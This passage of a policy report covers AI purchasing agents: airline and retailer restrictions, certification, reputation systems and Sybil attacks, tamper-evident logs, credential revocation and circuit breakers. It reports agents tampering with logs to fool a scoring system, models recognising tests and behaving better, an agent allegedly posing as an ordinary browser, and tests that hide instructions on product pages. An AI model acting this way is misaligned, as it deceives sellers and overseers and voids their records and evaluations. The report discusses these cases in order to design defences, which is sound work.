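A separate interface for agents is often clearer. For example, a seller could offer an MCP server or an A2A agent that gives quotes but doesn't accept orders. The agent would learn what it may do from the list of available actions. The seller still needs a rule for its ordinary website, because agents can use that too.

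The rule should distinguish at least between reading public pages, entering a customer's account, buying, and making a declaration that the law requires from a person. United's new policy shows why. Small (2026) writes in *United Is Banning AI Agents From Booking Flights* that agents can still browse the airline's website to compare fares. But according to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*, the revised terms require automated agents to get written permission before they access the site or app. These accounts conflict, and an agent's developer may also be unable to tell what the policy allows.

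### United, Delta and Amazon

United announced its policy on 11 November 2026. In the statement quoted in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, the airline said that sharing login details with outside assistants could expose sensitive information and lead to unintended purchases. It also argued that an agent can't make the declaration that passengers must give at check-in about banned substances in their luggage.

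The ban covers agents that work under a traveller's supervision and applies to travel agencies and booking sites. United reserves the right to cancel such bookings without notice but will honour those made before the announcement. Ordinary browsers, search engines and accessibility tools are exempt.

Delta is more permissive, but its position is less clear. Biometric Update reports that it lets agents book through customers' authenticated accounts and holds the customers responsible. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, sounded more cautious in a Bloomberg interview. Shaikh's *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents* quotes him as saying that Delta understands "who Lisa is, not who Lisa's agent is". He said Delta would allow only what it knows the customer wants, and gave check-in as an example. He didn't explain how Delta would know what the customer wants, or who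 would make the luggage declaration.

Delta's approach preserves the customer's choice but leaves her with the risk. If her agent redeems 120,000 miles by mistake, she and the airline have as little evidence as they would with any borrowed login.

Amazon has blocked Muse, an agent that Meta launched in September 2026, while Walmart has partnered with Meta, according to The Paypers' *United Airlines restricts AI agents over security risks*. Earlier, in November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes a shopping agent. Amazon alleged that the agent entered customers' accounts while posing as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that the agent acts for the customer and should have the same permissions.

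In March 2026, a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. She distinguished a customer's permission to enter an account from Amazon's authorization. An appeals court then put the order on hold while it considered the matter. Neither step was a final judgment, so developers would need to check the case's current status before relying on either side's argument.

### The right to refuse and its limits

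Site owners have good reasons to want control over agents. They pay for the servers, handle complaints and may have to refund purchases that customers say they never approved. A small seller that can't verify agents should be free to turn them away. A customer's consent also doesn't cover everyone the agent's actions affect, as in the gym waiting list example.

Companies can have commercial as well as security motives for restricting agents. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* quotes United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, saying he doesn't "want to create another middleman". Airlines fought over access to customers' data before these agents appeared. Skift reported that United had joined American, Delta and Southwest in blocking certain mileage-tracking services from members' accounts.

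A middleman can help customers by comparing prices and ignoring advertisements, which is why a seller may not want one. It can also harm customers by steering their purchases toward sellers that pay it a commission. Neither side's claim to speak for the customer should therefore be enough to decide whether the middleman gets access.

So far, the measurable effect on competition is small. In the week of Halloween 2026, agents accounted for 500 Uber Eats orders and four rides out of Uber's 320 million trips and deliveries, according to Engadget. Travelers can still find United's fares on comparison sites and buy tickets themselves. But Uber's numbers don't show how many people would use agents if more sites accepted them, and habits formed now may be hard to change.

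A site has the strongest case for refusing an agent when it blocks a specific action for a specific reason. For example, an airline that requires a luggage declaration has reason to ask a person to complete that step, but not to ban an agent from buying the ticket. Southwest lets people search for and compare flights in ChatGPT, then complete the purchase themselves on its website.

A site's refusal to admit AI agents deserves more scrutiny when the site dominates its market, because customers can't easily go elsewhere. It also deserves more scrutiny when the company admits its own shopping agent but excludes others, because the company has already accepted that an agent can do the job. Competition authorities could ask such companies to publish their conditions for access and apply them equally to their own agents. A seller with many rivals needs less oversight, because buyers who dislike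 its policy can choose another shop.

The seller of brackets could let any agent read its price list at a limited rate, accept quote requests through A2A, and take orders only from agents with a verified principal. If a site refuses the purchasing agent, the agent should stop and give the employee a link to complete the order. It should not disguise itself as an ordinary browser, even if the firm is entitled to buy the parts.

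## Judging an unknown agent by certificates and reputation

After a site admits the purchasing agent, the agent still has to decide whether to buy there, and the seller has to decide whether to accept the order. Before they first trade, each side can ask whether someone competent has examined the other's agent. Once an agent has traded for a while, the other side can also ask how its earlier trades went.

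### What a certificate can cover

Chan and colleagues suggest that a certificate might state which tools an agent can use, how capable it is after its owner modifies it, how much it may do without a person, or how it handles sensitive information. They advise certifiers to make only claims that current science can support. A certifier can inspect an agent's settings and confirm that it has no tool for sending email, but would struggle to show that the agent will never break a safety rule.

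The seller also has to know that the certificate belongs to the agent it is dealing with. A certifier may have tested one model with one set of instructions in March, while the agent that places an order in June runs a different model or different instructions. The deployer could sign a statement that nothing has changed, but then the seller depends on the deployer's honesty. Some processors can sign a record of the software they are running, which is better evidence, though it doesn't show what the software will do. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers can formally verify a rule-based bot against its specification, but that current proof systems can't handle a language model with 13 billion parameters.

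Certifiers can also fail to do their job. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. They cite evidence that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. This is adverse selection, since a site with something to hide gains the most from a certificate that is easy to get. To prevent it, Chan and colleagues suggest overseeing certifiers and requiring them to publish their procedures. A buyer could also ask how many applicants a certifier has turned down.

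A certificate is useful for things a firm can't see, such as what a seller's agent does with a confidential drawing. The firm doesn't need one for anything it can easily check. For example, it can measure a bracket on arrival and refuse to pay for a bad one.

### Conformance tests and safety tests

A conformance test checks whether a system follows a standard as written. To test a seller's agent, a laboratory could send it an A2A version 1.0 request and check that the reply contains the required fields. The right answer is known in advance, so a machine can check the reply, and another laboratory should get the same result.

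In a safety test, the tester looks for ways the agent could cause harm. They might hide instructions on a product page, send a false invoice or try to talk the agent into revealing its budget. No list of such situations is complete, and the same agent may pass a test one day and fail it the next.

An agent can do well on tests of message format and badly on tests of behavior, or the reverse. It could send a perfectly formatted A2A order for 400 brackets when the firm wanted 40. Another agent might reject every false invoice but leave the version number out of its messages, so that sellers misread them. A certificate should therefore name the test, the version of the standard and the date. A buyer who sees only "A2A certified" can expect the agent's messages to be readable, but can't assume that it will act correctly.

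### Why agents that pass alone can fail together

Suppose two dealers offer the same discontinued bearing, and each uses an agent to update its price every hour. Dealer A wants to be the cheapest, so its agent charges 1% less than dealer B. Dealer B has no stock and would have to buy the bearing from A, so its agent charges 25% more than A. Both rules make sense, and both agents would pass a test against a rival with a steady price. Together, they multiply A's price by 0.99 × 1.25 = 1.2375 in every round. A $100 bearing costs about $842 after ten rounds, although neither agent has broken its rule.

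Reid and colleagues call this kind of problem a joint evaluation gap. No single company can test the whole system, because it can't look inside other companies' agents or run them in its own laboratory. It can test against stand-ins, such as copies of its own agent, but then the results depend on its guesses about how other companies build theirs. Copies that share a goal also won't reveal failures such as deceptive bargaining, which arise only when agents have different goals.

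A joint test environment would need several features:

- Agents from different owners, with goals that really conflict
- Conditions close to real trading, including the usual protocols, delays and some hostile participants
- Runs long enough for slow failures, such as the rising bearing price, to appear
- Records of every interaction, with results that all the participants can see
- A way for new organisations to enter their agents

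According to Reid and colleagues, several groups are already building environments for joint testing, but researchers are still working on the methods. A marketplace could make joint testing a condition of entry. Nobody can require it on the open web, where the owners of the most dangerous agents have the least reason to take part. Honest companies may hesitate too, because a full record of the tests could reveal how far their agents will lower a price. To protect them, the operator could keep the transcripts private and publish only the failures.

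A clean test result also applies only to the agents that took part. Even if 20 agents trade safely for a month, a new agent with an unfamiliar pricing rule can cause a price spiral.

### When a change should void a certificate

Chan and colleagues leave open when an issuer should revoke a certificate. A reasonable rule is that a certificate lapses when something changes that could affect the property it covers. This rule is this report's own proposal, and no standards body has adopted it. The table applies it to the purchasing agent.

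| Change | Conformance certificate | Safety certificate |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | Needs a quick retest, as the model may fill in messages differently | Void until a retest |
| The supplier adds a tool, or a tool's description changes | Valid, unless the tool handles protocol messages | Void until a retest with that tool |
| The firm raises the budget from $2,000 to $5,000 | Valid | Void above $2,000 |
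| The firm removes a permission | Valid | Usually valid |
| The protocol gets a new version | Void for the new version | Needs a retest if the change affects approvals or payments |
| The agent stores what it learns from each dealing | Valid | Expires on a fixed date |

The last row reflects Chan and colleagues' concern that a claim about an agent's future behavior may become outdated as the agent continues to operate. The first row depends on the supplier knowing about the change. If an AI company can update a model without changing its name, the supplier needs a fixed version of the model or a promise of advance notice of updates.

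Strict rules can also discourage useful updates. If every update voids the certificate, the supplier may put off a security fix to avoid losing orders. The certifier could instead let the supplier install the fix immediately but lower the agent's spending limit until the retest.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a certifier puts the purchasing agent through 300 trials and sees no failures. If the trials are independent and the agent fails each one with probability *p*, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.01. The certifier can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1%. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives a quick estimate of the limit.

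At a failure rate of 1%, a firm that places 50 orders a year would average one failure every two years, which may be acceptable if each order is small. The software supplier has 300 such customers, so it could face 150 failures a year. To lower the limit to one failure in 10,000 dealings, the certifier would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The calculation also requires trials that are independent and resemble real dealings. If the certifier wrote 30 scenarios and ran ten slightly different versions of each, the 300 trials may provide little more evidence than 30 would, and the limit would then be nearly 10%. Attackers make the problem worse because they choose what the agent sees. A trick that turns up in one of every 1,000 ordinary dealings may never appear in the test, but an attacker who discovers it can use it every time.

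Even this weak limit holds only if the agent behaves the same way in tests and in use. An owner can submit a careful agent for testing and deploy a different one. A model may also detect signs of a test, such as an invented company or a payment system that accepts any card number, and behave better. If it recognizes 270 of the 300 trials as tests, only the other 30 show its normal behavior, and the limit is again nearly 10%. If it recognizes them all, the test sets no limit on failures in real use. The certifier usually doesn't know how many trials the model recognized, so it can't correct the figure.

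A certifier can test agents the way a mystery shopper tests a shop, by placing small real orders under names the seller doesn't know. These tests are hard to recognise, but they cost money, so there will be few of them. Reputation systems are attractive because they draw on reports from real customers, which are far more plentiful.

### When cheating and starting again pays

A bad reputation deters a swindler only if losing a good name costs more than the fraud brings in. Let *G* be the gain from cheating, *C* the cost of a new identity and *R* the value of the old reputation. Cheating and returning under a new name pays when

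*G* > *C* + *R*.

Suppose the parts firm pays a dealer $300 in advance for bearings, and the dealer keeps the money. A new identity costs $1, and the old reputation would have brought in another $50 of profit. The dealer gains $300 and loses $51, so it comes out $249 ahead. If it first had to leave a $400 deposit that it would forfeit for cheating, it would lose $451 and end up $151 behind.

This assumes that every fraud leads to a forfeited deposit. If the dealer gets away with half its frauds, the expected cost falls to about $226, and cheating pays again unless the deposit is more than $549. The dealer could also cheat ten customers on the same day and collect $3,000 before anyone claimed the $400. Whoever holds the deposit therefore has to limit how many open orders it covers.

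The value of a reputation depends on how others treat newcomers. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies what happens when people can easily change names. If a new dealer gets the same terms as an established one, a dealer that cheats and then changes its name loses nothing, so *R* is zero. The other traders can make a name worth keeping by requiring newcomers to accept worse treatment until they have a good record, which the paper calls "paying their dues".

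In the example, a new dealer might have to give a $10 discount on each of its first five orders. A dealer that abandoned its old name would pay that $50 again. Customers would have to demand the discount on at least 30 orders to deter a $300 fraud through dues alone, and honest newcomers would have to give it too.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement can produce significantly more cooperation than "paying dues", in which newcomers accept poor treatment from established players. Their proof applies to a large population of players who meet at random, have finite lives, can change identities and occasionally make mistakes. Purchasing agents choose their sellers, so the result doesn't apply exactly. But a buyer still can't tell an honest newcomer from a swindler with a new name.

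Charging for names would also help, but it could shut out poor people and people unsure that joining is worth the fee. Friedman and Resnick preferred to let people commit to keeping one identifier, according to a passage quoted in the blog post *Cheap Pseudonyms, Privacy, and Sex Offenders* (2007). A dealer that did so could ask for better terms immediately, because it could not escape a bad reputation by switching names.

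### One owner behind many names

An agent can also use false identities to invent a good reputation. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many independent ones. Reid and colleagues trace the classic form to a 2002 paper by John Douceur, who showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

Suppose a dealer has four real ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. One satisfied customer gave it a 1 and three dissatisfied customers gave it a 0, so the average is 0.25. The dealer then creates 96 fake identities that each give it a 1. The new average is (4 × 0.25 + 96 × 1) / 100 = 0.97, and a purchasing agent that accepts any score above 0.9 will buy from the dealer.

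If the rating service can detect that all 96 identities belong to one principal, it can count their ratings as one. The average becomes (1 + 1) / 5 = 0.40, and the purchasing agent rejects the dealer. Using the median of the original 100 ratings would not have helped, because most of them were false.

Counting principals requires identity binding, and how well it works depends on what a new principal costs. If the dealer sets up four companies and spreads the false ratings among them, its score rises to 5/8, or about 0.63. At $50 per company, that modest increase costs $200, whereas more software identities may cost almost nothing.

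Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows how easily a count of registered agents can mislead. The site claimed 1.5 million, but when the security company Wiz examined its database in early 2026, it found only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each (Wiz, *Hacking Moltbook*). The site didn't limit how fast agents could be registered, so anyone could register millions with a simple program. It also had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

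Anyone who treated the 1.5 million accounts as independent opinions would have badly overcounted, since each owner had 88 agents on average. Owning that many is not fraud in itself, and the average doesn't show how many owners used their agents to deceive anyone. Wiz also found that an intruder could take over any account, including those with the highest scores on the site's "karma" system, so a swindler could steal a reputation as well as invent one.

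### What each remedy excludes and misses

The main remedies for false identities each raise the cost of deception in a different way.

| Remedy | How it hinders a swindler | Whom it may exclude | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forfeitable deposits | Cheating costs money | Sellers with little cash | Frauds that nobody proves, or that bring in more than the deposit |
| One credential per person | Each person gets one voice | People without accepted documents | Credentials that people rent out or sell |
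| Ratings tied to real transactions | A false rating requires a purchase | People harmed by an agent they never hired | Sellers that buy from themselves |
| Ratings weighted by source | Unknown raters have little influence | Newcomers without connections | Trusted raters who are mistaken, bribed or hacked |

Deposits are the easiest of these to understand, but someone has to hold the money and judge complaints. If the judge always believes the buyer, a dishonest buyer can threaten to have an honest dealer's $400 taken away. If the buyer has to prove the fraud in court, a $300 loss may not be worth pursuing.

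Proof of personhood would give each person at most one basic credential, which all of that person's agents would share. This comes close to the single identifier that Friedman and Resnick wanted. Reid and colleagues note that existing checks often rely on state documents, phone numbers or credit cards, which are hard to scale. The credential also shows only that a person exists, so a swindler could pay 96 people to use theirs, much as sellers already pay for false product reviews. A company is not a person, so a rating service would have to decide whether to count a firm with 50 employees as one rater or 50.

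A rating service could instead accept ratings only from paying customers, but the dealer can get around this by paying itself. If it buys 96 of its own $50 bearings and the payment company charges 3%, it loses only $144 in fees. It can then cheat one customer out of $300 and still make a profit. The rule also prevents ratings from outsiders, such as the gym customer who lost a place on a waiting list because of someone else's agent.

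Weighting ratings by source means trusting an opinion more if it comes from someone the parts firm already trusts, or from someone that source trusts. One proposed Ethereum standard would let agents sign endorsements of other agents and also record refusals. If the firm refused to rely on a dealer, no other agent's endorsement could override that refusal in the firm's own decisions.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) sets a dollar limit on each of these trust relationships. Suppose two honest firms trust a swindler's agents, one for up to $200 and the other for up to $300. Any payment from an honest firm to the swindler has to pass through one of these two links, so no more than $500 can be at risk. The swindler can create 10,000 more identities that trust each other for millions of dollars without raising that total.

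The system also reserves part of the trust for each payment, so ten simultaneous orders can't rely on the same $500. A good or neutral report releases the reserved amount, while a bad one uses it up permanently. A hostile buyer might therefore file false complaints to use up the trust between honest firms. To limit this, the design makes buyers earn trust by paying honest sellers first, and it restricts the length of each path. The damage can't exceed a fixed multiple of what the hostile buyer has paid.

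In the researchers' tests, losses stayed within the limit with up to 10,000 false identities, and approving a typical payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21. But AgentValve is a prototype, and the tests used past blockchain transactions and artificial data. The limit also rises whenever honest firms extend more trust, so a swindler can honour small orders and then cheat on a large one.

AgentValve's initial trust comes from selected participants called TrustRoots. A new provider pays one of them to get its first link, so newcomers still face an entry fee. The parts firm would have to trust whoever chose the TrustRoots. It also couldn't buy from an honest seller if no path with enough trust connected them.

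### ERC-8004 and NANDA

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for finding agents and judging them. It uses Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public record that many computers maintain together. The proposal, *ERC-8004*, describes a layer of trust for agents that have no existing relationship, with three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a permanent number and a link to a file that describes it.
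- The reputation registry stores ratings from other parties.
- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as having someone else repeat it.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how people used the system on Ethereum and two other blockchains from its launch in January 2026 to 13 May. It found no working validation registry, so only the identity and reputation registries could help a buyer.

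| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
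| Median cost of pushing an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered agents were placeholders. Registrations had passed 550,000 by October, according to Zhang and colleagues, but that count is a poor guide to how many agents a buyer could hire. Xia and colleagues found that few of the projects they surveyed explicitly implemented ERC-8004.

Xiong and colleagues looked for likely Sybils by tracing which account first sent money to each reviewer and grouping the reviewers with a common source. A common source is strong evidence of coordination when the reviewers also use the same scores and labels, as those in the largest groups did. But it doesn't prove that the reviewers have a single owner, because a company that pays its customers' first fees would create a similar pattern. Some of the flagged reviewers may therefore be honest.

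Other findings don't depend on this method. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there normally use. Reviewers also entered different kinds of numbers in the same field, including marks out of 5, marks out of 100 and revenue in dollars, so an average of them has no clear meaning.

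The scores were also easy to change. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, but the system accepted extreme values, so a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought the average to zero. Even with ratings limited to 100, one perfect mark was enough to lift the typical agent past 90. The registry forbids owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account.

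The amounts at stake were small. The median agent on Base had received about $0.70 in payments that the researchers could trace to it, and the mean was $16.74. The researchers didn't establish whether any buyer lost money because of a false score. An agent's identity can also change owners, so a swindler could buy an agent that already has a good record.

The ERC-8004 specification does not present the raw average as a reliable score. It warns of Sybil attacks, tells users to choose whose ratings they count, and expects other companies to build better scoring systems on top of it. In the public discussion of the standard, one participant argued against building in a single deposit scheme because it would not suit the range of uses. That is a fair reason to keep the base simple, but Xiong and colleagues found that the expected systems for judging reviewers did not exist yet. They recommend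 tying ratings to payments, fixing the scales, using medians, limiting the influence of each principal, and making influence cost more as the stakes rise.

MIT's Project NANDA takes a less open approach. It is building a federated registry, in which many institutions each run a part. The project would score agents on accuracy, timeliness and past incidents, which is easier to interpret than a general mark out of 100. Each institution could check who joins its part, but one careless institution could let in a thousand false agents that the others then accept.

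Reid and colleagues describe NANDA as early infrastructure still under development and give no figures for its use. They warn that its scores would come from agents' reports about each other, so agents could collude to distort them, and no operator would be responsible for the final score. The parts firm shouldn't treat either system's scores as a reason to pay a stranger in advance.

### Too much praise

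Even honest ratings can mislead. Suppose a dealer completes 100 orders and receives 20 ratings, of which 19 are good. Its score is 95%, but the share of satisfied customers could be anywhere from 19% to 99%, depending on the 80 who left no rating. Unhappy customers may keep quiet because they fear a bad rating in return or don't want to spend more time on the matter.

Agents can add to the problem by rating a seller too soon. The purchasing agent finishes its task when the seller confirms the order, but the brackets don't arrive until Thursday. If it rates the seller on Monday, it can judge only how smoothly the conversation went.

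Specific facts are more useful here than overall ratings. The firm could look up the number of completed orders, late deliveries and unresolved complaints, and have ordinary code compare them. "Three unresolved complaints in 200 orders" is harder to misread than an average of 4.8 stars. The order system can also record late deliveries automatically, including those to customers who never leave a rating.

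### Leaders that stay ahead

A high score attracts orders, which bring more ratings. Reid and colleagues call this reputation capture, in which well-known agents keep their lead regardless of how good they are. If every purchasing agent picks the dealer with the most good ratings, a better and cheaper dealer may never get its first order.

Reid and colleagues mention ceilings and resets as possible corrections, which are fairly easy to apply to scores the infrastructure already tracks. A rating service could stop counting ratings more than two years old, or give no extra credit beyond the first 500. But each correction discards information. A dealer with 20 years of good service has given buyers more evidence than one with six months, even if both now show the same score.

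Buyers can help newcomers directly, but the same help is available to a swindler using a new name. The parts firm could give one order in ten to an unknown dealer, keep those orders under $100 and pay after delivery. These limits would give an honest dealer a chance to build a record while leaving little for a dishonest one to steal.

### Appeals against a bad rating

Suppose the purchasing agent misreads a part number, orders the wrong bearing and gives the dealer the lowest rating when it arrives. Under ERC-8004, the firm can withdraw the rating, but the record stays visible, marked as withdrawn. The dealer can attach a reply, but if the firm refuses to withdraw the rating, the registry has no procedure for deciding who is right.

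A dealer's reply to a disputed rating may be enough when a person reads it, but it has no effect on agents that look only at the average rating. An appeal needs someone other than the two parties to examine the order, the delivery record and the messages. It also needs a deadline, because a small dealer could lose weeks of business while waiting for a decision. If the dealer wins, the correction has to reach every service that copied the rating.

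During the appeal, the rating service could show the rating as disputed and leave it out of the score. A swindler would then dispute every bad rating to keep a clean record for as long as possible. A small fee, refunded if the dealer wins, would discourage this, and the service could limit how many ratings a dealer may dispute at once. Certifiers need a similar procedure, since an agent that wrongly loses its certificate may lose all its customers the same day.

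## Recording actions, revoking access and responding to incidents

A dealer appealing against a bad rating and a firm whose agent bought 400 brackets instead of 40 both need a record of the order. They can't rely on running the agent again to see what it did. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop noted that incidents are hard to reproduce because an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Agents' actions therefore have to be recorded as they happen, before anyone knows whether the record will be needed.

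### What to record

An investigator who looks at an agent's act months later has to reconstruct six things. A seller could keep this record of the order for brackets:

| Field | Entry | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Purchasing agent, copy 417, software version 3.2 | Which copy to stop, and which other orders the same flaw may affect |
| Principal | The parts firm, and the issuer that vouched for it | Who owes the money |
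| Grant | Fingerprint of the signed grant, and the result of the seller's check | Whether the agent had authority for this order |
| Request | 40 brackets for $1,850, delivery on Thursday | What the agent asked for |
| Result | Accepted, order number 5521 | Whether the act took effect |
| Time | Monday, 10:42:03 | Whether the order came before or after a revocation |

Clock errors can make logs show events in the wrong sequence. If the seller's clock runs four seconds slow, an order from a firm's agent that arrives at 10:42:07 is logged at 10:42:03. If the firm had withdrawn the agent's authority at 10:42:05, the seller's log would wrongly show that the order came first. Both sides should set their clocks from a common source and record the same order number in their logs, so that an investigator can match the entries.

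The log should also record refused requests. A purchasing agent that tries to spend $2,400 and fails has done no damage, but the firm will want to know before the agent tries something else. Each entry should also identify the instruction that led to it, because one instruction can produce many actions. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic summary of an article sponsored by the security company BeyondTrust, cites the company's research in which coding agents, responding to about 132,000 requests, asked to run about 1.28 million commands in four weeks, or nearly ten per request.

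### Why the receiving system needs its own copy

An agent with enough access can alter the records of its own actions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to fool the system that scored their work. In a TechRadar opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga advises organisations to treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and to keep the receiving system's log where the agent can't reach it.

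In the parts example, the receiving system is the seller's order system. It writes its entry from the message that arrived, so an intruder who controls every computer at the parts firm can't change that entry. But the seller can, and might want to if it shipped 400 brackets by mistake. Each side therefore needs a copy and a way to show that nobody has edited either copy.

Chained hashes provide this. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a different fingerprint. In a chained log, the fingerprint of each entry also covers the fingerprint before it:

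*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the new entry, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and H is the hash function. If entry 2 is the order for 40 brackets and the seller later changes the quantity to 400, the fingerprint of entry 2 changes and no longer matches the one used to calculate the fingerprint of entry 3. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

The seller could hide the break by recalculating every later fingerprint too. To prevent this, it has to give the latest fingerprint to somebody else from time to time, for example in each order confirmation. If an outside service receives a fingerprint every hour, a forger can rewrite at most the last hour of records without being caught.

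A chain can't show that an entry was true when the seller wrote it, or that the seller recorded everything. The buyer's copy helps with both. If an order appears in only one of the two logs, at least one log is wrong, though the parties may still disagree about which.

### What a log should leave out

A complete log also contains sensitive information. A seller's log may include customers' addresses and confidential drawings, and a private person's agent may have mentioned an illness or a job interview in its request. Copying all of this to an outside service would give thieves another target.

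The seller can keep only fingerprints in the chain and put the messages in an encrypted store that few employees can open. When the seller no longer needs a message, it can delete the message and leave the fingerprint, so the rest of the chain can still be verified.

A fingerprint alone can still reveal a simple fact. Someone who knows that an entry contains only a whole-dollar price of up to $2,000 can instantly calculate all 2,000 possible fingerprints and see which one matches. The seller can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before calculating the fingerprint, then deleting that number along with the message.

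It is harder to decide how long to keep the contents, because evidence of an incident may not matter until months later. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* advises companies to work out, before an incident happens, how to preserve evidence while meeting their privacy and data minimisation duties. One reasonable compromise is to keep records of logins, permissions and changes for a year and delete the text of routine conversations much sooner.

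### Two ways to revoke access

A firm that discovers a problem has to withdraw its agents' credentials, and other companies' systems have to detect the withdrawal. The firm can issue credentials that expire quickly and stop renewing them, or each service can check with the issuer whether a credential is still valid.

If a firm runs 1,000 agents that each make 20 requests a minute, and their credentials last up to ten minutes, the agents can make as many as 1,000 × 20 × 10 = 200,000 more requests after the firm stops renewing the credentials. With one-minute credentials, the maximum falls to 20,000. Both maximums assume that every agent renewed just before the cutoff. If renewals are spread evenly over time, the expected number is half as large.

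| Method | Most requests after revocation | Routine work for the issuer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute credentials | 200,000 | 100 renewals a minute |
| One-minute credentials | 20,000 | 1,000 renewals a minute |
| Status check on every request | Only those already in progress | 20,000 checks a minute |
| Status check, with each answer reused for 30 seconds | 10,000 | 2,000 checks a minute, if each agent uses one service |

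Short credential lifetimes make agents more dependent on the issuer. If the issuer goes down for five minutes, every agent with a one-minute credential stops, while about half of those with ten-minute credentials can keep working through the outage. Status checks also depend on the issuer, and they slow each request. They also reveal to the issuer where the agent is trading. Services can avoid this by downloading a general list of revoked credentials instead, but the list will always be slightly out of date.

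A service also has to decide what to do when a status check gets no answer. If it accepts the request, an intruder who can block the checks keeps their access. If it refuses, a fault at the issuer stops legitimate trade. The sensible choice depends on the request, so a seller could keep showing prices to an agent whose status it can't confirm but refuse its orders.

Neither method helps until somebody notices the problem. If that takes three hours, the 1,000 agents will already have made 3.6 million requests. Cutting the lifetime of credentials from ten minutes to one then reduces the total by only about 5%, from 3.8 million to 3.62 million. A firm with slow monitoring would gain far more from better alarms than from shorter-lived credentials.

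Revoking an agent's access can also miss keys that other companies issued. According to Lebanon24, the coding service OpenCode told 1.4% of the users of its hosted product that outsiders might have obtained their access keys for other companies' AI models. Some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the company that issued a key could cancel it, and the account holder had to know about the leak before asking. The parts firm should therefore list every key its agent can use, who issued it and the quickest way to cancel it.

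### Circuit breakers at three levels

Participants in the NIST workshop also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports. A circuit breaker automatically halts activity as soon as a set limit is crossed.

The parts firm could use ordinary code to freeze a single agent's payments after two refusals in a row or three orders in an hour. The firm can make these limits strict because a false alarm causes only some delay, and the purchasing manager can lift the freeze herself.

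A platform can detect patterns that none of its customers can see. Suppose 60 of the software supplier's 300 customers have agents that all switch to the same delivery address within ten minutes. Each change might look normal to the customer whose agent made it, but a payment service that handles payments for all 300 could hold those 60 payments and let the others through. Its contract can state when it may do this and how a customer can object.

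Some failures spread across several platforms. An agent that one payment service has blocked may still have an account with another, and agents running a faulty software release may be trading on 20 sites at once. A shared circuit breaker would pass an alarm from one platform to the rest, but as Reid and colleagues found, no standards body has brought the operators together to build one.

Stock markets show what such a breaker needs. All US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, unless the fall comes near the end of the day. They can do this because they all use the same index, they are few and already regulated, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has approved the rule. The open web has no common measure of the danger from agents, and no regulator has authority over all the sites they visit. Someone would have to pay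 for the service, decide which alarms are credible and take responsibility for mistakes.

The law would also be uncertain. A platform that halts an honest customer's agent because of another platform's alarm may breach its contract with that customer. If competing platforms agree to refuse the same customer, a competition authority may ask them to justify it. Legislators could protect platforms from liability when they halt an agent in good faith, but honest customers would then bear the losses from false alarms unless the law also compensated them.

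False alarms would probably outnumber correct ones. Lebanon24 reports that one AI lab disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations. A detector that caught all six and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other evaluations would produce 141 false alarms, so about 96% of its alarms would be false. Trading on the web differs from a lab's evaluations, but any detector of rare events has this problem.

A false alarm does more harm when the breaker blocks more agents. If platforms blocked every agent that uses a certain freight tool, the parts firm could wait a day, but a hospital might run short of supplies. A dishonest seller could also set off the breaker on purpose to shut out its rivals' customers. A shared system could reduce these risks by acting in stages. One platform's alarm might cause the others to pause only large payments, and a full halt might require independent evidence from a second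 platform. Any halt should lapse after a short time unless a named person renews it.

### Undoing what an agent has done

Halting an agent does not undo what it has already done, and how much a rollback can restore depends on timing. If the purchasing agent orders 400 brackets and the payment is still in escrow, the seller can cancel the order and release the money. Once the seller has cut the steel, a refund leaves it with brackets it may not be able to sell. If the agent has sent a confidential drawing to a stranger, a rollback cannot undo the disclosure.

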